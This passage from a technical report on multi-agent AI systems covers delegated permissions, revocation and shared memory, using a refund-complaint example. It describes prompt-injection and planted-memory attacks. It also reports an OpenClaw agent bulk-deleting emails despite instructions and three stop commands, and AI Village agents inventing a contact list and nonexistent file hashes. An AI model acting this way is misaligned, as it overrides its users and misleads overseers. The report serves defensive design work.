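If the agent used Ana's login, its requests would reach the payment system under her name alone. South calls that impersonation and reserves "delegation" for arrangements that name both the user and the agent. The standard doesn't guarantee that the token in step 3 permits less than the old one, and Dantuluri and Sundi rate token exchange as only partly meeting the requirement for narrower permissions. The company therefore has to configure its server to enforce it.

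South and colleagues' 2025 design involves the user more directly. It uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an everyday login, and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the limits on the agent's authority and an expiry time. It may also include an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service that trusts the company's login provider can then verify that this user authorised this agent for this purpose.

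Both designs rely on a central server. Some other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuit, let an agent narrow a token by itself. The agent adds a restriction, for example "order 9021 only", and passes the result on. In a Macaroon, a one-way calculation combines the old signature with the new restriction to produce a new signature. The next agent receives only the new signature, so it can't recover the old one and remove the restriction.

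This saves a request to the server at every handover, which helps when many short-lived agents delegate to one another. However, as South points out, cancelling such tokens is still largely unsolved, since the server may have no record of them. A company that controls its whole team is usually better off with the central server, because it can apply one policy and cancel tokens in one place.

### Complaint 417 with narrowed tokens

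Call Ana's original grant A₀ and the scopes granted at successive handovers S₁, S₂ and so on. After n handovers, the agent at the end of the chain has the effective authority

**Aₙ = A₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or what the sets have in common. An action is permitted only if it falls within Ana's grant and within the scope of every handover since. Another handover can therefore remove permissions but never add any. The lowest limit applies to amounts and numbers of uses, and the earliest expiry applies to times.

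Tran-Truong and colleagues build the same rule into their system. A new permission must stay within its parent's purpose, types of data, operations and destinations. It must also allow fewer further handovers than its parent, so every chain of delegation ends. The system refuses a request that exceeds the parent's authority instead of trimming it to fit, which means someone finds out about the mistaken request.

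Suppose that at 10:00 on Tuesday Ana gives the orchestrator permission, for 30 minutes, to read order 9021 and make one refund of up to £60 on it. The table shows what happens if later requests mistakenly exceed these limits and the server trims them to fit.

| Agent | Scope in the handover | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Ana's grant, A₀ | Read order 9021; one refund of up to £60 on it; until 10:30 |
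| Records agent | Read order 9021 for one hour | Read order 9021 until 10:30 |
| A sub-agent of the records agent | Read orders 9021 and 9022 until 10:10 | Read order 9021 until 10:10 |
| Payments agent | One refund of up to £100 on order 9021 until 10:15 | One refund of up to £60 on order 9021 until 10:15 |

The records agent can't pay anyone, and the payments agent can't read the order. The orchestrator is more exposed, because it must hold the refund permission to pass it on. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator gets everything in A₀ but nothing beyond it.

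As before, the records agent relies on Monday's outdated note. At 10:06 the payments agent requests a refund of £60. The token is genuine, belongs to this agent, and covers refunds on order 9021. The amount is within the limit, and the token is unused and valid for another nine minutes. Every check passes, so the customer receives a second £60.

The colleague who refunded the order on Monday used his own authority, so his refund doesn't count towards Ana's limit of one. An idempotency key doesn't help either, because his refund and the agent's are separate requests with different keys. The records agent had permission to read the order's refund history, but nothing required it to.

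The company could prevent the mistake by adding a condition that total refunds on an order must not exceed its price. The service would add Monday's £60 to the requested £60 and refuse the request because £120 exceeds the £60 price. The service has to get the amount already refunded from the payment system. If it relied on the records agent's report, the outdated note would lead it to approve the second refund despite the new rule.

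The intersection rule also fails to enforce limits that several agents share. Suppose the orchestrator gives two payments agents a token each for one refund of up to £60. Each token is within Ana's grant, but together they exceed it by allowing two refunds. To prevent this, the server has to keep a shared count and subtract from it before issuing each token. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking authority in transactions by people, organisations and agents, works this way. It reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. The reservation is a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both claim the same £60.

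### The confused deputy

In practice the payments agent probably serves many managers and has a standing permission to refund any order, which makes it a potential confused deputy. If the records agent passes on the hidden instruction about order 9022 and the gateway checks only whether the payments agent may refund that order, the gateway approves the refund and the attacker gets the money.

According to Reid and colleagues, language models are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. In a variant of this failure, an agent without the necessary permission starts a new agent that has it and delegates the action to the new agent.

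Reid and colleagues recommend giving the receiving agent at each handover only the permissions for its part of the task. They also recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry. This check works only if it uses the authority that came with the task. The payments agent's standing permission then sets an upper limit on what it may do, and each refund also needs a token that can be traced to someone entitled to order it. The variant with the new agent also fails, because the new agent can't receive more authority than its creator has.

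Surapani and colleagues use two chains to explain the problem. The first records who passed authority to whom, and runs from Ana through the orchestrator to the payments agent, while the second records where information came from, and runs from the customer's complaint through the records agent. Prompt injection works when the system treats text from the second chain as if it had authority from the first. They therefore propose that the check consider both chains, so that a request that originates in a customer's text doesn't gain Ana's authority merely because one of her agents repeated it. This requires the system to track which text prompted each request, which is difficult once a model has mixed many texts in its context.

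*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that gives agents separate permissions for individual actions, and provides some evidence that task-specific limits matter. In one scenario, the system blocked all three malicious calls and let the intended work finish. A simpler system that limited only the lifetime of a permission and the number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. In other scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These are small tests that the designers wrote for their own system, but they make it clear that an expiry time and a call limit can't restrict an agent to the right actions.

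Neither remedy helps if the bad request falls within the task. Ana's grant covers a refund on order 9021, so a customer who invents a convincing complaint about that order can still get the refund.

### Whose authority an agent should use

Designers disagree about whether an agent should borrow its user's authority or have authority of its own.

Borrowing the user's rights is attractive because the agent can never do more than the user could. If a trainee who can't issue refunds asks the payments agent for one, the agent can't issue it either. But if Ana can also read staff files and approve much larger payments, an agent that inherits all her rights can too. Tallam rejects full inheritance because it violates least privilege.

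An agent with authority of its own appears under its own name and can work when no user is present, for example on a nightly check of unpaid refunds. Reid and colleagues favour this model. They would enter each agent in the organisation's access system with a defined set of permissions, and would not let it use its principal's credentials. The danger is that the trainee can now obtain a refund by asking an agent that has permission to make one. Tallam adds that an agent limited to its own permissions may be unable to finish a task that needs the user's permissions.

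Requiring both would settle much of the dispute. The action must be within what Ana may do, within what the company lets this agent do, and within the grant for this task. Surapani and colleagues give a reason to apply both the user's limit and the company's: a user may ask for something company policy forbids, and a company may connect an agent to tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use. The two-name tokens described above give the gateway the information it needs to apply both limits.

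It is still hard to set permissions for an agent that serves a group, such as one that answers questions in a shared chat, because the group's members may have different permissions. Limiting the agent to what all of them may see could make it useless, while pooling their permissions would reveal one member's data to the others. South reports that no widely used protocol supports such agents. His white paper recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. In a shared chat, the company would have to reconsider those permissions whenever someone joins.

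### Permissions that change during a task

Suppose that at 10:05 Ana learns about Monday's refund and cancels the task. What happens next depends on when the system checks authority, and Tallam compares three possibilities.

If the system checks only at the start, the refund at 10:06 goes ahead, because the team had permission at 10:00. If it checks at every access, it stops the refund, but the task may end halfway and someone may have to undo earlier steps. If it checks before delivering the final result, it can withhold a report from someone who has lost the right to read it, but it cannot stop a payment that has already been made. Tallam regards the choice as a matter of policy but favours checking at every access for agents that work at machine speed. Reid and colleagues also want permission changes to interrupt agents that are already running.

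Checking again only helps if the gateway is notified that Ana has withdrawn the permission. Otherwise, an agent that makes v calls per second can make up to v × T further calls in the T seconds before the token expires. At ten calls per second, a token with 30 minutes left allows 18,000 calls. The limit on uses described earlier caps that number whatever the agent's speed. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which such limits reduced the number of unauthorised operations 120-fold. In a team that makes payments, even one unauthorised call may be unacceptable.

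The cancellation also has to reach every agent further down the chain. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' system, cancelling one permission cancels all those derived from it. Before each action, the system checks that the agent's own permission and every one above it are still valid. This matters when agents take work from a queue, because an agent may pick up its part after someone has cancelled the whole task. In tests of five such cases, the system refused all five actions, while a fixed list of approved destinations allowed them all because the destinations were still approved.

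Cancelling an agent's permissions doesn't stop the agent. If someone shuts down an orchestrator but not the sub-agents it started, those sub-agents may keep running without anyone's knowledge. Such orphaned sub-agents use computing time and money even if they have lost all their permissions, and they can do more harm if a token is still valid somewhere. Reid and colleagues recommend what they call recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator passes the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, which pass it on to theirs.

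The signal may not arrive, for example if the orchestrator crashes before sending it. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend a time limit after which each agent stops automatically, and limits on how many sub-agents may run and how much they may consume. A short time limit is safer but can interrupt long tasks. For complaint 417, sub-agents could stop at 10:30, when Ana's grant expires.

### Where narrowing stops working

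Tran-Truong and colleagues ran the most informative test of these mechanisms so far. They set up five office tasks, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code, in which one agent delegated work to another. The attacks arrived through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. In one experiment, a small model carried out 45 tasks under attack and 45 without. With no checks, confidential data leaked in 38 of the attacked tasks. With narrowed permissions, it leaked in nine, and the agents completed all 45 tasks that were not under attack.

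All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and the attacker got it to include confidential information. The researchers prove that a check of this kind can't prevent such leaks. Its result depends only on who is acting, for what purpose, the declared type of data and where the data are going, not on what the message contains. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow a harmful one for which those four things are the same.

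Any team that communicates with the public has this weakness. An agent with permission to answer the customer in complaint 417 could include another customer's address in its reply. A filter that reads outgoing messages might catch this, but the one in the study also blocked four of five legitimate messages. It blocked any message containing the confidential text, even though most tasks required the agent to send that text to someone entitled to see it. A usable system would need both kinds of check, with a more selective filter.

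Narrowing also can't fix an original grant that is too broad. When the researchers added one convenient but unnecessary external destination to the first permission in the chain, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the checking software worked as before. When they left out a permission that the task required, all 45 ordinary tasks failed. An organisation will notice a missing permission within minutes because work stops, but it may not notice an unnecessary one until someone exploits it. This creates constant pressure to make grants too broad, and agents increase that pressure because their steps are hard to predict.

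The checks are fast. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision, compared with hundreds of milliseconds or more for a model's response. Their system also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so limits on authority are only as strong as the proof of identity they rely on. These tests did not use a live model. In practice, most of the effort is likely to go into writing the rules and keeping them up to date.

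### Authorisation across a whole task

The mechanisms described so far check one action or one handover at a time. Tallam argues that this isn't enough, because a series of permitted steps can produce a result the recipient was never entitled to. He uses the term "authorization propagation" for the task of keeping authority valid from the first request to the final result.

Tallam argues that even if no agent could ever be tricked, a team would still have to settle what authority passes from one agent to the next, whether permissions are still valid when an agent uses them, and whether someone who may see two pieces of information separately may also see what they reveal together. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs text that a visitor typed into a form as a database command. Developers solved that problem by separating data from commands, but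 websites still needed access control afterwards. Tallam is answering people who expect a similar solution for prompt injection, after which ordinary security methods would take care of the rest.

The last question is the hardest. In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's value. An orchestrator splits up the work, a retrieval agent collects documents, and another agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent is allowed to read the general files on the deal but not a memo in a committee's restricted workspace. Even if every individual read is permitted, the combined information can reveal something the analyst shouldn't know. If the memo is left out, however, she might think the summary is complete. The system should tell her that it has omitted a relevant source, but that fact can itself be sensitive.

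Tallam derives seven requirements:

1. Each agent has its own identity and explicit, limited permissions.
2. Every delegation is explicit, applies only to the task at hand, and leaves a record.
3. Software checks authority each time an agent retrieves data.
4. The organisation can forbid particular combinations of data, and software enforces this before anyone receives the result.
5. A single record covers the authorisation history of the whole task, so that a reviewer doesn't need to consult the live system.
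6. The organisation deliberately chooses when to check authority, instead of accepting whatever the software does by default.
7. After a violation, investigators can find every result that depends on the improper access.

The mechanisms in this section largely address the first three and the sixth, but the fourth remains mostly open. Tallam doesn't claim to solve it, and Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on combining information among the main gaps. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. He also cites a system by Palumbo and others that tracks how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another, and raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

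Tallam describes three faults in one company's AI platform. In the first, a gateway failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave the session wider access. In the second, the system reported that it had set up the limits on a workspace when it had not. In the third, software packages that nobody had verified could still present valid credentials. Engineers fixed the first two by making the system refuse access when a step fails. No attacker was involved, which supports Tallam's claim that authority can widen by accident. But the first two faults concern ordinary user sessions and could occur in software without any agents, so they are weak evidence for a problem specific to teams. Tallam also says that three cases from one system don't prove his model.

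The seventh requirement deals with the effects of improper access that remain after the access is revoked. Suppose the retrieval agent did read the restricted memo, and an administrator withdraws its access an hour later. By then, the analyst has read the summary containing information from the memo, and another agent may have used that information in a forecast. Tallam wants investigators to be able to find all results that drew on the memo, flag those that people have already received, and correct the permission that allowed the access.

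He represents a task as a graph in which each point is an action and each arrow shows data passing from one action to another. Investigators can follow the arrows forward from the improper read and treat every result they reach as suspect. The method misses results if the system failed to record an arrow, for instance when agents exchanged information through a shared file. It also flags too many results, because once the memo has entered an agent's context window, anything that agent writes afterwards might depend on it, and no record of data transfers can show which sentences do. An agent that handles one task and then stops leaves far fewer suspect results than one that works through complaints all day in the same context.

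## Managing what agents remember and share

While permissions limit what an agent can access from now on, memory management covers the information the team already holds. It involves deciding which information to keep, who may read it, how long to rely on it, and how to correct or remove it.

### Three places where agents keep information

An agent's context holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls, and normally disappears when the instance ends. A long-term store is a file or database that belongs to one agent and outlasts the session. When an entry looks relevant, the agent's software copies it into the context. A shared store works the same way, except that several agents write to and read from it.

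While the team works on complaint 417, the customer's message is in the records agent's context. The agent's long-term store might contain a tip for searching the refunds table. Monday's note, "no refund issued", is in the shared store. A mistake in the context spoils one session, while a mistake in the long-term store can affect all of that agent's later sessions. A mistake in the shared store can mislead the whole team.

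Many systems need finer divisions than "private" and "shared". *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial memory service called MemClaw and distinguishes four levels of visibility. An entry may be visible to one agent, a defined group, or everyone in the customer's organisation, or it may have its own explicit rules.

Agents can also use shared storage as memory when it wasn't set up for that purpose. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some agents left goals in stored data for later agents to pursue, and that some did the same through shared files when the official memory function was switched off. Ana's engineers therefore have to apply their memory rules to every folder, ticket and document that more than one agent can edit.

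### What to keep and what to leave out

An agent that restarts halfway through a job has only what its software reloads. To continue reliably, it needs four things:

- its task, in the principal's own words, including what counts as finished
- its limits, including any action that needs approval first
- its commitments to others, such as a promise to answer the customer by noon
- what it has already done, including actions it started but hasn't confirmed

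Unconfirmed actions are easy to overlook. If the payments agent requests a refund at 10:06 and crashes before recording the result, the instance that replaces it will find no refund in its notes and request another. The idempotency key described earlier prevents a second payment only if the new instance sends the same key, so the software has to save the key before it sends the first request.

Some information doesn't belong in memory at all. An access token in a shared note may work for anyone who reads the note. Personal details often come with a fact that the team does need. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a set of privacy tests for agents that serve several people, gives the example of scheduling a meeting. The agent needs to know that an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment.

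Sensitive information isn't always easy to recognise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that helps a research group with crystallography. It saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared guide because they improve the agent's work. The methods hint at her unpublished research, and the agent may summarise them when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Each saved item looks like harmless technical advice, so a filter that searches for names and account numbers would miss it.

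### How shortening a context can remove an instruction

A context window has a fixed size, and a long task can fill it. Many agents then use compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the session with a summary. The agent continues from the summary, which can omit important instructions. If Ana wrote "check with me before refunding anyone" at the start of a long session, the summary might contain only "working through refund complaints". The agent would then continue the task without her instruction.

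Repeated summaries also make mistakes harder to catch. As Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains, an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action log. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it without seeing the evidence.

A well-known case from February 2026 probably involved a lost instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes. Willison (2026), a software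 developer, reproduced her account on his blog, with a description of her screenshots.

Yue explained that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. This is a first-hand account from someone who knows the field, but the cause is her own diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possible cause. The agent's configuration files had contained instructions to be proactive, and Yue had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but said she might have missed one.

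According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the rule, so the model could have given that answer even if compaction had removed the rule. Losing the rule wouldn't explain why three new commands to stop had no effect.

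After the incident, the agent added the rule to a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the file's contents effectively survive compaction, whereas an instruction given only in the chat is likely to be lost eventually. Standing limits should therefore be in a file that the software reloads in full after every compaction. The model may still fail to follow a reloaded rule, so for deletions and payments the team also needs a permission check outside the model. Such a check would have stopped Yue's agent whatever its context contained.

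### What one entry should contain

Readers have no way to judge a note that contains only the words "no refund issued". Margalit and colleagues define each write to a shared store as five pieces of information: the agent that wrote it, the content, who may see it, its place in time, and its provenance. MemClaw also records whether an entry is still current and links it to any entry that replaced it. Monday's note needs a few more details because the team may use it to decide about a payment.

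| Field | Monday's note as a managed entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Order 9021, amount refunded: £0 |
| Author | records-0, Monday's instance of the records agent |
| Source | The refunds table in the payment system |
| Time | Read from the source at 09:10 on Monday, written at 09:12 |
| Task | First review of complaint 417 |
| Readers | Agents and people in Ana's team |
| Expiry | 17:00 on Monday |
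| Verification | Matched the refunds table at 09:10 on Monday |

The content consists of a thing, a property and a value rather than a free-form sentence, so software can find every entry about refunds on order 9021 and compare the amounts.

Author and source are separate because an agent often writes down what someone else claimed. If a customer says he never received a refund and the records agent notes this, the agent is the author and the customer is the source. If the store keeps only the author, the customer's claim will look like the agent's finding.

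The entry also records two times: when the agent read the fact and when it wrote the note. If an agent copies Monday's note on Tuesday, the copy has a new writing date but the fact is still a day old. Hu and Ramachandran's experiment showed that a note that looks newer than it is can mislead an agent. The memory software should fill in the author and writing time itself, and carry the original reading time over to any copy. If the model could fill in these fields, an error or an attacker's text could change them.

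A "verified" label needs the same care. "Matched the refunds table at 09:10 on Monday" shows what somebody checked and when, whereas a simple yes would still be attached to the note on Tuesday, even if the table had changed by then. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling files as verified or agent-generated, and instructing models to give the verified ones more weight. The labels help most when ordinary software also acts on them, because a model can fail to follow that instruction.

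### Checking entries on the way in

*Memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, can hold a new entry until a reviewer approves it, rejects it, merges it with another or has the system forget it. A decision takes effect only if the request gives the correct entry number and agent, and the entry is still pending. The system returns the same error whichever condition fails, so a person guessing entry numbers learns nothing from the failures. However, all reviewers share one credential, so these checks separate agents but not the people or organisations reviewing the entries.

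In a busy team, nobody could approve every note by hand. Ana might reserve human approval for entries that change how agents work, such as a new refund procedure, and leave facts about individual orders to automatic checks.

Automatic checks can interfere with one another. Margalit and colleagues found this in their own product, where a filter rejects near-duplicates immediately and a separate program looks for contradictions later. A new entry that contradicts an old one may use almost the same words, so the filter can reject it before the second program checks it. For example, a team that recorded "refund issued on order 9021" and "no refund issued on order 9021" as plain sentences could lose the correction as a supposed duplicate and keep the outdated note. Comparing the refund amounts, £0 and £60, would be safer.

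A check on writes to memory must also consider who can read the entry. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, a write to a shared store should keep or narrow the information's audience and never silently widen it. If the records agent summarises a restricted fraud file in a note, the note should have the same readers as the file.

### Filtering entries on the way out

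Most memory systems search by meaning. They turn the agent's question and the stored entries into lists of numbers, and return the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A highly relevant entry can still be secret or out of date, so the design by Margalit and colleagues adds further steps. It finds candidate entries, removes those the agent may not read, sets aside those that newer entries have replaced, attaches the provenance, and then delivers a ranked list.

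They express the access rule as a condition on every result:

**w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)**

A memory store must return an entry only if the organisation's rules entitle the requesting agent to see entries with that visibility. This must hold for every way of reading the store, but MemClaw's designers found an exception when they tested it. An agent that requested an entry directly by its number could receive it even if the entry belonged to another agent or group in the same organisation, because the software checked only the organisation. The operator fixed the fault during the study. The designers tested their own service and did not compare it with others, but a published fault is more useful than a perfect score because it shows builders where to look for problems.

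*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) puts the access rule in system software that the agents can't alter. In 450 trials with three models and all entries marked private, no agent retrieved another's entries. In another 450 trials, the agents shared most of their memories but kept conversations private, and none of the 1,798 entries retrieved was a conversation. A fixed rule should achieve this if the software identifies the user correctly. But the paper describes how an agent might register as a user's most recent session before the real session does, and the software would then protect the wrong person's data. The rule also controls only reading, so a malicious agent can still write false information for others to find.

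### Re-checking, correcting, deleting and restoring

No filter on the store would have caught the error in complaint 417, because Ana's colleague never updated the notes and so no second entry contradicted the first. An agent could discover the change only by returning to the original source. Reid and colleagues call this external re-grounding and recommend doing it periodically. For payments, it is better to check immediately before acting, since a weekly check could miss a refund made yesterday.

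With the managed entry in place, Tuesday would go as follows:

1. At 10:02 the records agent searches the shared store for refunds on order 9021.
2. The memory software returns Monday's entry marked as expired, and rules out its use for a payment until somebody has checked it.
3. The records agent reads the refunds table and finds £60, paid on Monday afternoon.
4. It writes a new entry with the amount £60, the new reading time and a link to the old entry, which the software marks as replaced.
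5. The orchestrator receives the answer "already refunded" and doesn't ask for a payment.

The expiry time gives less protection than it seems to. The colleague made the refund on Monday afternoon, so the old entry was wrong for a few hours before it expired. A shorter expiry time would reduce that gap but not close it, and would make agents recheck facts that hadn't changed. The rule in step 2 should therefore apply to payments even when the entry hasn't expired. There is a smaller gap between step 3 and the payment, when another refund could arrive. Only the limit on total refunds that the payment system enforces, described in the previous section, closes this second gap.

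Agents that have already read an entry still have the old version after it is corrected. Margalit and colleagues give the example of one agent updating a delivery address while another continues to use the old one. In MemClaw's strictest writing mode, a new entry became visible in about the time one search takes. But an agent that copied the old address into its context an hour earlier won't see the new one until it searches again. The software can make agents read the entry again before they act or, if it keeps a list of which agents read the old entry, notify them of the change.

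Copies also make deletion difficult. If a customer asks the company to delete his details, removing one entry leaves any summaries that other agents made from it. Provenance helps because each derived entry lists the entries it came from. In Margalit and colleagues' test, the software correctly reconstructed all 50 chains of entries, each four steps deep, and identified every writer. These links exist only for entries that pass through the store, so they don't cover a sentence that an agent pasted into an email.

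The company may also want to undo many changes at once, for example after a faulty agent has written bad notes all morning. Reid and colleagues recommend saving the state of a long task at intervals so that operators can return to the last version known to be good. But old versions can contain outdated facts. If Ana restored the shared notes from Monday noon, "no refund issued" would become current again. After a restoration, the software should mark facts about the outside world as unverified, and the team should keep its current list of completed payments. For the same reason, an investigation needs the behavioural log, a separate record that the agents can't edit or roll back.

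### The contact list that never existed

Unlike Monday's note, which was once true, the AI Village's 93-person contact list, mentioned at the start, was false from the beginning. The agents spent several weeks in May and June 2025 working to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the operators' own account, describes how the list arose.

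When o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. During the search that followed, Claude Opus 4 rebuilt a "list" from its own mailbox, consisting of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venue addresses, and o3 later added some media outlets. o3 also reported hashes for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline summarised by a language model and marked as possibly inaccurate.

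The agents worked about two hours a day, so a four-day search is consistent with Reid and colleagues' estimate that each agent spent more than eight hours on it. The operators write that the agents eventually gave up and accepted that the list had never existed, but Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end the search. The event did take place, with 23 people in a San Francisco park.

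Human corrections probably had so little effect because they arrived in the chat when the false belief was already in the agents' memories. The operators observed that the other agents tended to believe o3's inventions and save them as facts. An organiser named Adam later told the agents that a related false belief had spread in the same way. One of them had made up the claim that sign-up responses had gone missing, and then they had all recorded it. A correction to such a belief has to change every private memory as well as the shared file, or the belief will return from an uncorrected copy.

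A provenance label would have shown Sonnet as the file's author, with no source and no contents, so an agent that found the file could have seen that a teammate had just created it. Reid and colleagues propose such labels, along with monitoring that people can read, but consider neither a complete remedy. They also point out that the error spread even though the agents came from several companies, so using different models gives limited protection. Months later the operators banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

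Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures for the story but never managed to share them properly, and it seems to have forgotten them. The team used worse ones. The operators say they don't yet understand why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. A shared store therefore needs rules for adding useful information as well as for keeping out false information.

### Planted memories

An attacker can plant a false memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team of agents that reviews and releases software. An outsider's comment on a proposed change contains a prompt injection. The reviewing agent summarises the comment, and its software saves the summary. Later, the release agent retrieves the summary as trusted background and publishes malicious code.

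Saving the text makes the attack harder to recognise, because the summary appears under the reviewing agent's name even though the original comment came from a stranger. The attack also lasts longer than an ordinary prompt injection, because it can affect sessions that start after the attacker has left. *Always-On Agents* warns that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

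Zou and colleagues' main proposed defence is a trust label that stays with information as agents transform it. Software labels the stranger's comment as untrusted before any model reads it. A summary of the comment inherits the label, as does any plan based on the summary. A program outside the model can then refuse to release software if the decision relies on untrusted information. The evidence for this design is a security analysis and a comparison with existing products, which can't establish how many planted entries it would stop in use.

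Strict labels can also stop a team from working. Almost everything Ana's agents handle begins with a customer's message, and if one untrusted sentence made everything derived from it untrusted, no complaint could lead to a refund. The label has to restrict only particular uses. For example, the customer's text may prompt a search for his order, but the decision to pay must be based on the payment records.

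In the office-task experiment by Tran-Truong and colleagues, narrower permissions prevented most of the leaks, but the result doesn't separate attacks through shared memory from other attacks. Narrower permissions limit what a misled agent can do, but they leave the false entry in memory. The next agent to read it will be misled too, so a team that blocks a misled agent's action should also trace and delete the entry that caused it.

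### Leakage between people

The same mechanisms can carry true information to the wrong person. Context leakage occurs when information an agent holds for one principal appears in its work for another. Reid and colleagues attribute it partly to training, which mostly uses conversations with a single user and so gives models little practice in tracking who may know what.

Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% in summaries of meetings. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which tested models on 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each one, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a surprise birthday party, and agree that he mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know. He and a fifth person then join the meeting. Afterwards, the model writes a summary for all five, with instructions to protect privacy.

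GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries on average. Over ten runs per transcript, it leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts. Average rates across the six models tested ranged from 9% to 57%. The model with the lowest rate also left out the public information 64% of the time, so its low rate was partly due to omitting information in general. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help.

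These numbers are from 2023, and the test involved single models, not teams or stored memories, so they are weak evidence of how often a current team would leak. The test is still useful because the secret and the request were in the same context, and only the model's judgement could prevent a leak. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that newer frontier models still violate privacy, and do so increasingly as a conversation continues. A short test can therefore overstate how safe an agent will be after a day of dealing with complaints.

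Gupta and colleagues tested whole systems on 265 scenarios from workplaces such as hospitals and airlines. They asked separately whether a fact was appropriate for the task and whether a given person was entitled to see it. A nurse, for example, may be entitled to know something that still shouldn't influence a particular decision. Every task could be completed without a violation. Even the best models failed to filter information reliably, and they passed on inappropriate information more often when it looked relevant. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels on who may see what in about 81% of cases, which suggests that some of these judgements are hard for people too.

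People also differ in what they consider private, and *Who Remembers What?* (2026) accounts for this in its test. Each invented user has nine items of personal data that are always private, plus facts whose privacy depends on one person's answers to a survey. The researchers leave these facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and give the agent an unrelated task. They record whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact enters the text from which the system creates memories, and whether it reaches the user's own memory store or another user's. A team could use the same method to find which step in its own system leaks private data.

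Ordinary software can stop a memory store from returning one user's entries to another. The survey of memory security describes experiments with invented users in which any one of three measures could block such leaks: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering by owner during the search, or checking the owner of each result. Information that an agent already holds legitimately is harder to control. Reid and colleagues recommend using a separate context for each task and principal, and giving agents only the data they may pass on. They also describe a method in which the agent never handles the real data. The agent writes a placeholder, as in "send the reply to [customer address]", and a separate program checks the recipient's permission and inserts the address. This works for addresses and account numbers, but less well for text the agent has to understand, such as a complaint.

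### How much to share

Shared memory saves agents from repeating searches and lets one continue where another stopped. Gupta and colleagues compared systems without memory to systems with private, shared or combined stores. Memory made agents better at using only information appropriate to the task, but more information reached people who weren't entitled to it. Dividing the data among separate agents reduced violations considerably, largely because the agents shared less of everything. Each protective measure they studied also made the systems worse at their work, though a perfect agent would have faced no such trade-off.

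Whether shared notes are worth the risk depends on what a team stores in them. Promises, approvals and unfinished steps are often recorded nowhere else, so agents that don't share them will duplicate work or break commitments. By contrast, the payment system holds the authoritative refund status of order 9021. A copy in the notes is faster to check but can be wrong. For facts like this, agents could record only where to find them.

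A pointer is useful only to an agent that has permission to follow it. Under the narrowed permissions in the previous section, the payments agent can't read order 9021, so it has to rely on the records agent's report. Read access would let it check the order itself, but would also expose customer data to one more agent. Ana's engineers could avoid this by having the payment system return only the amount that can still be refunded on the order.

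## Recording what agents do

Unlike a memory store, a behavioural log should only grow, with its entries in the order the recording software receives them. Investigators read it afterwards, and monitoring software can read it while the team is still working.

### What an entry contains

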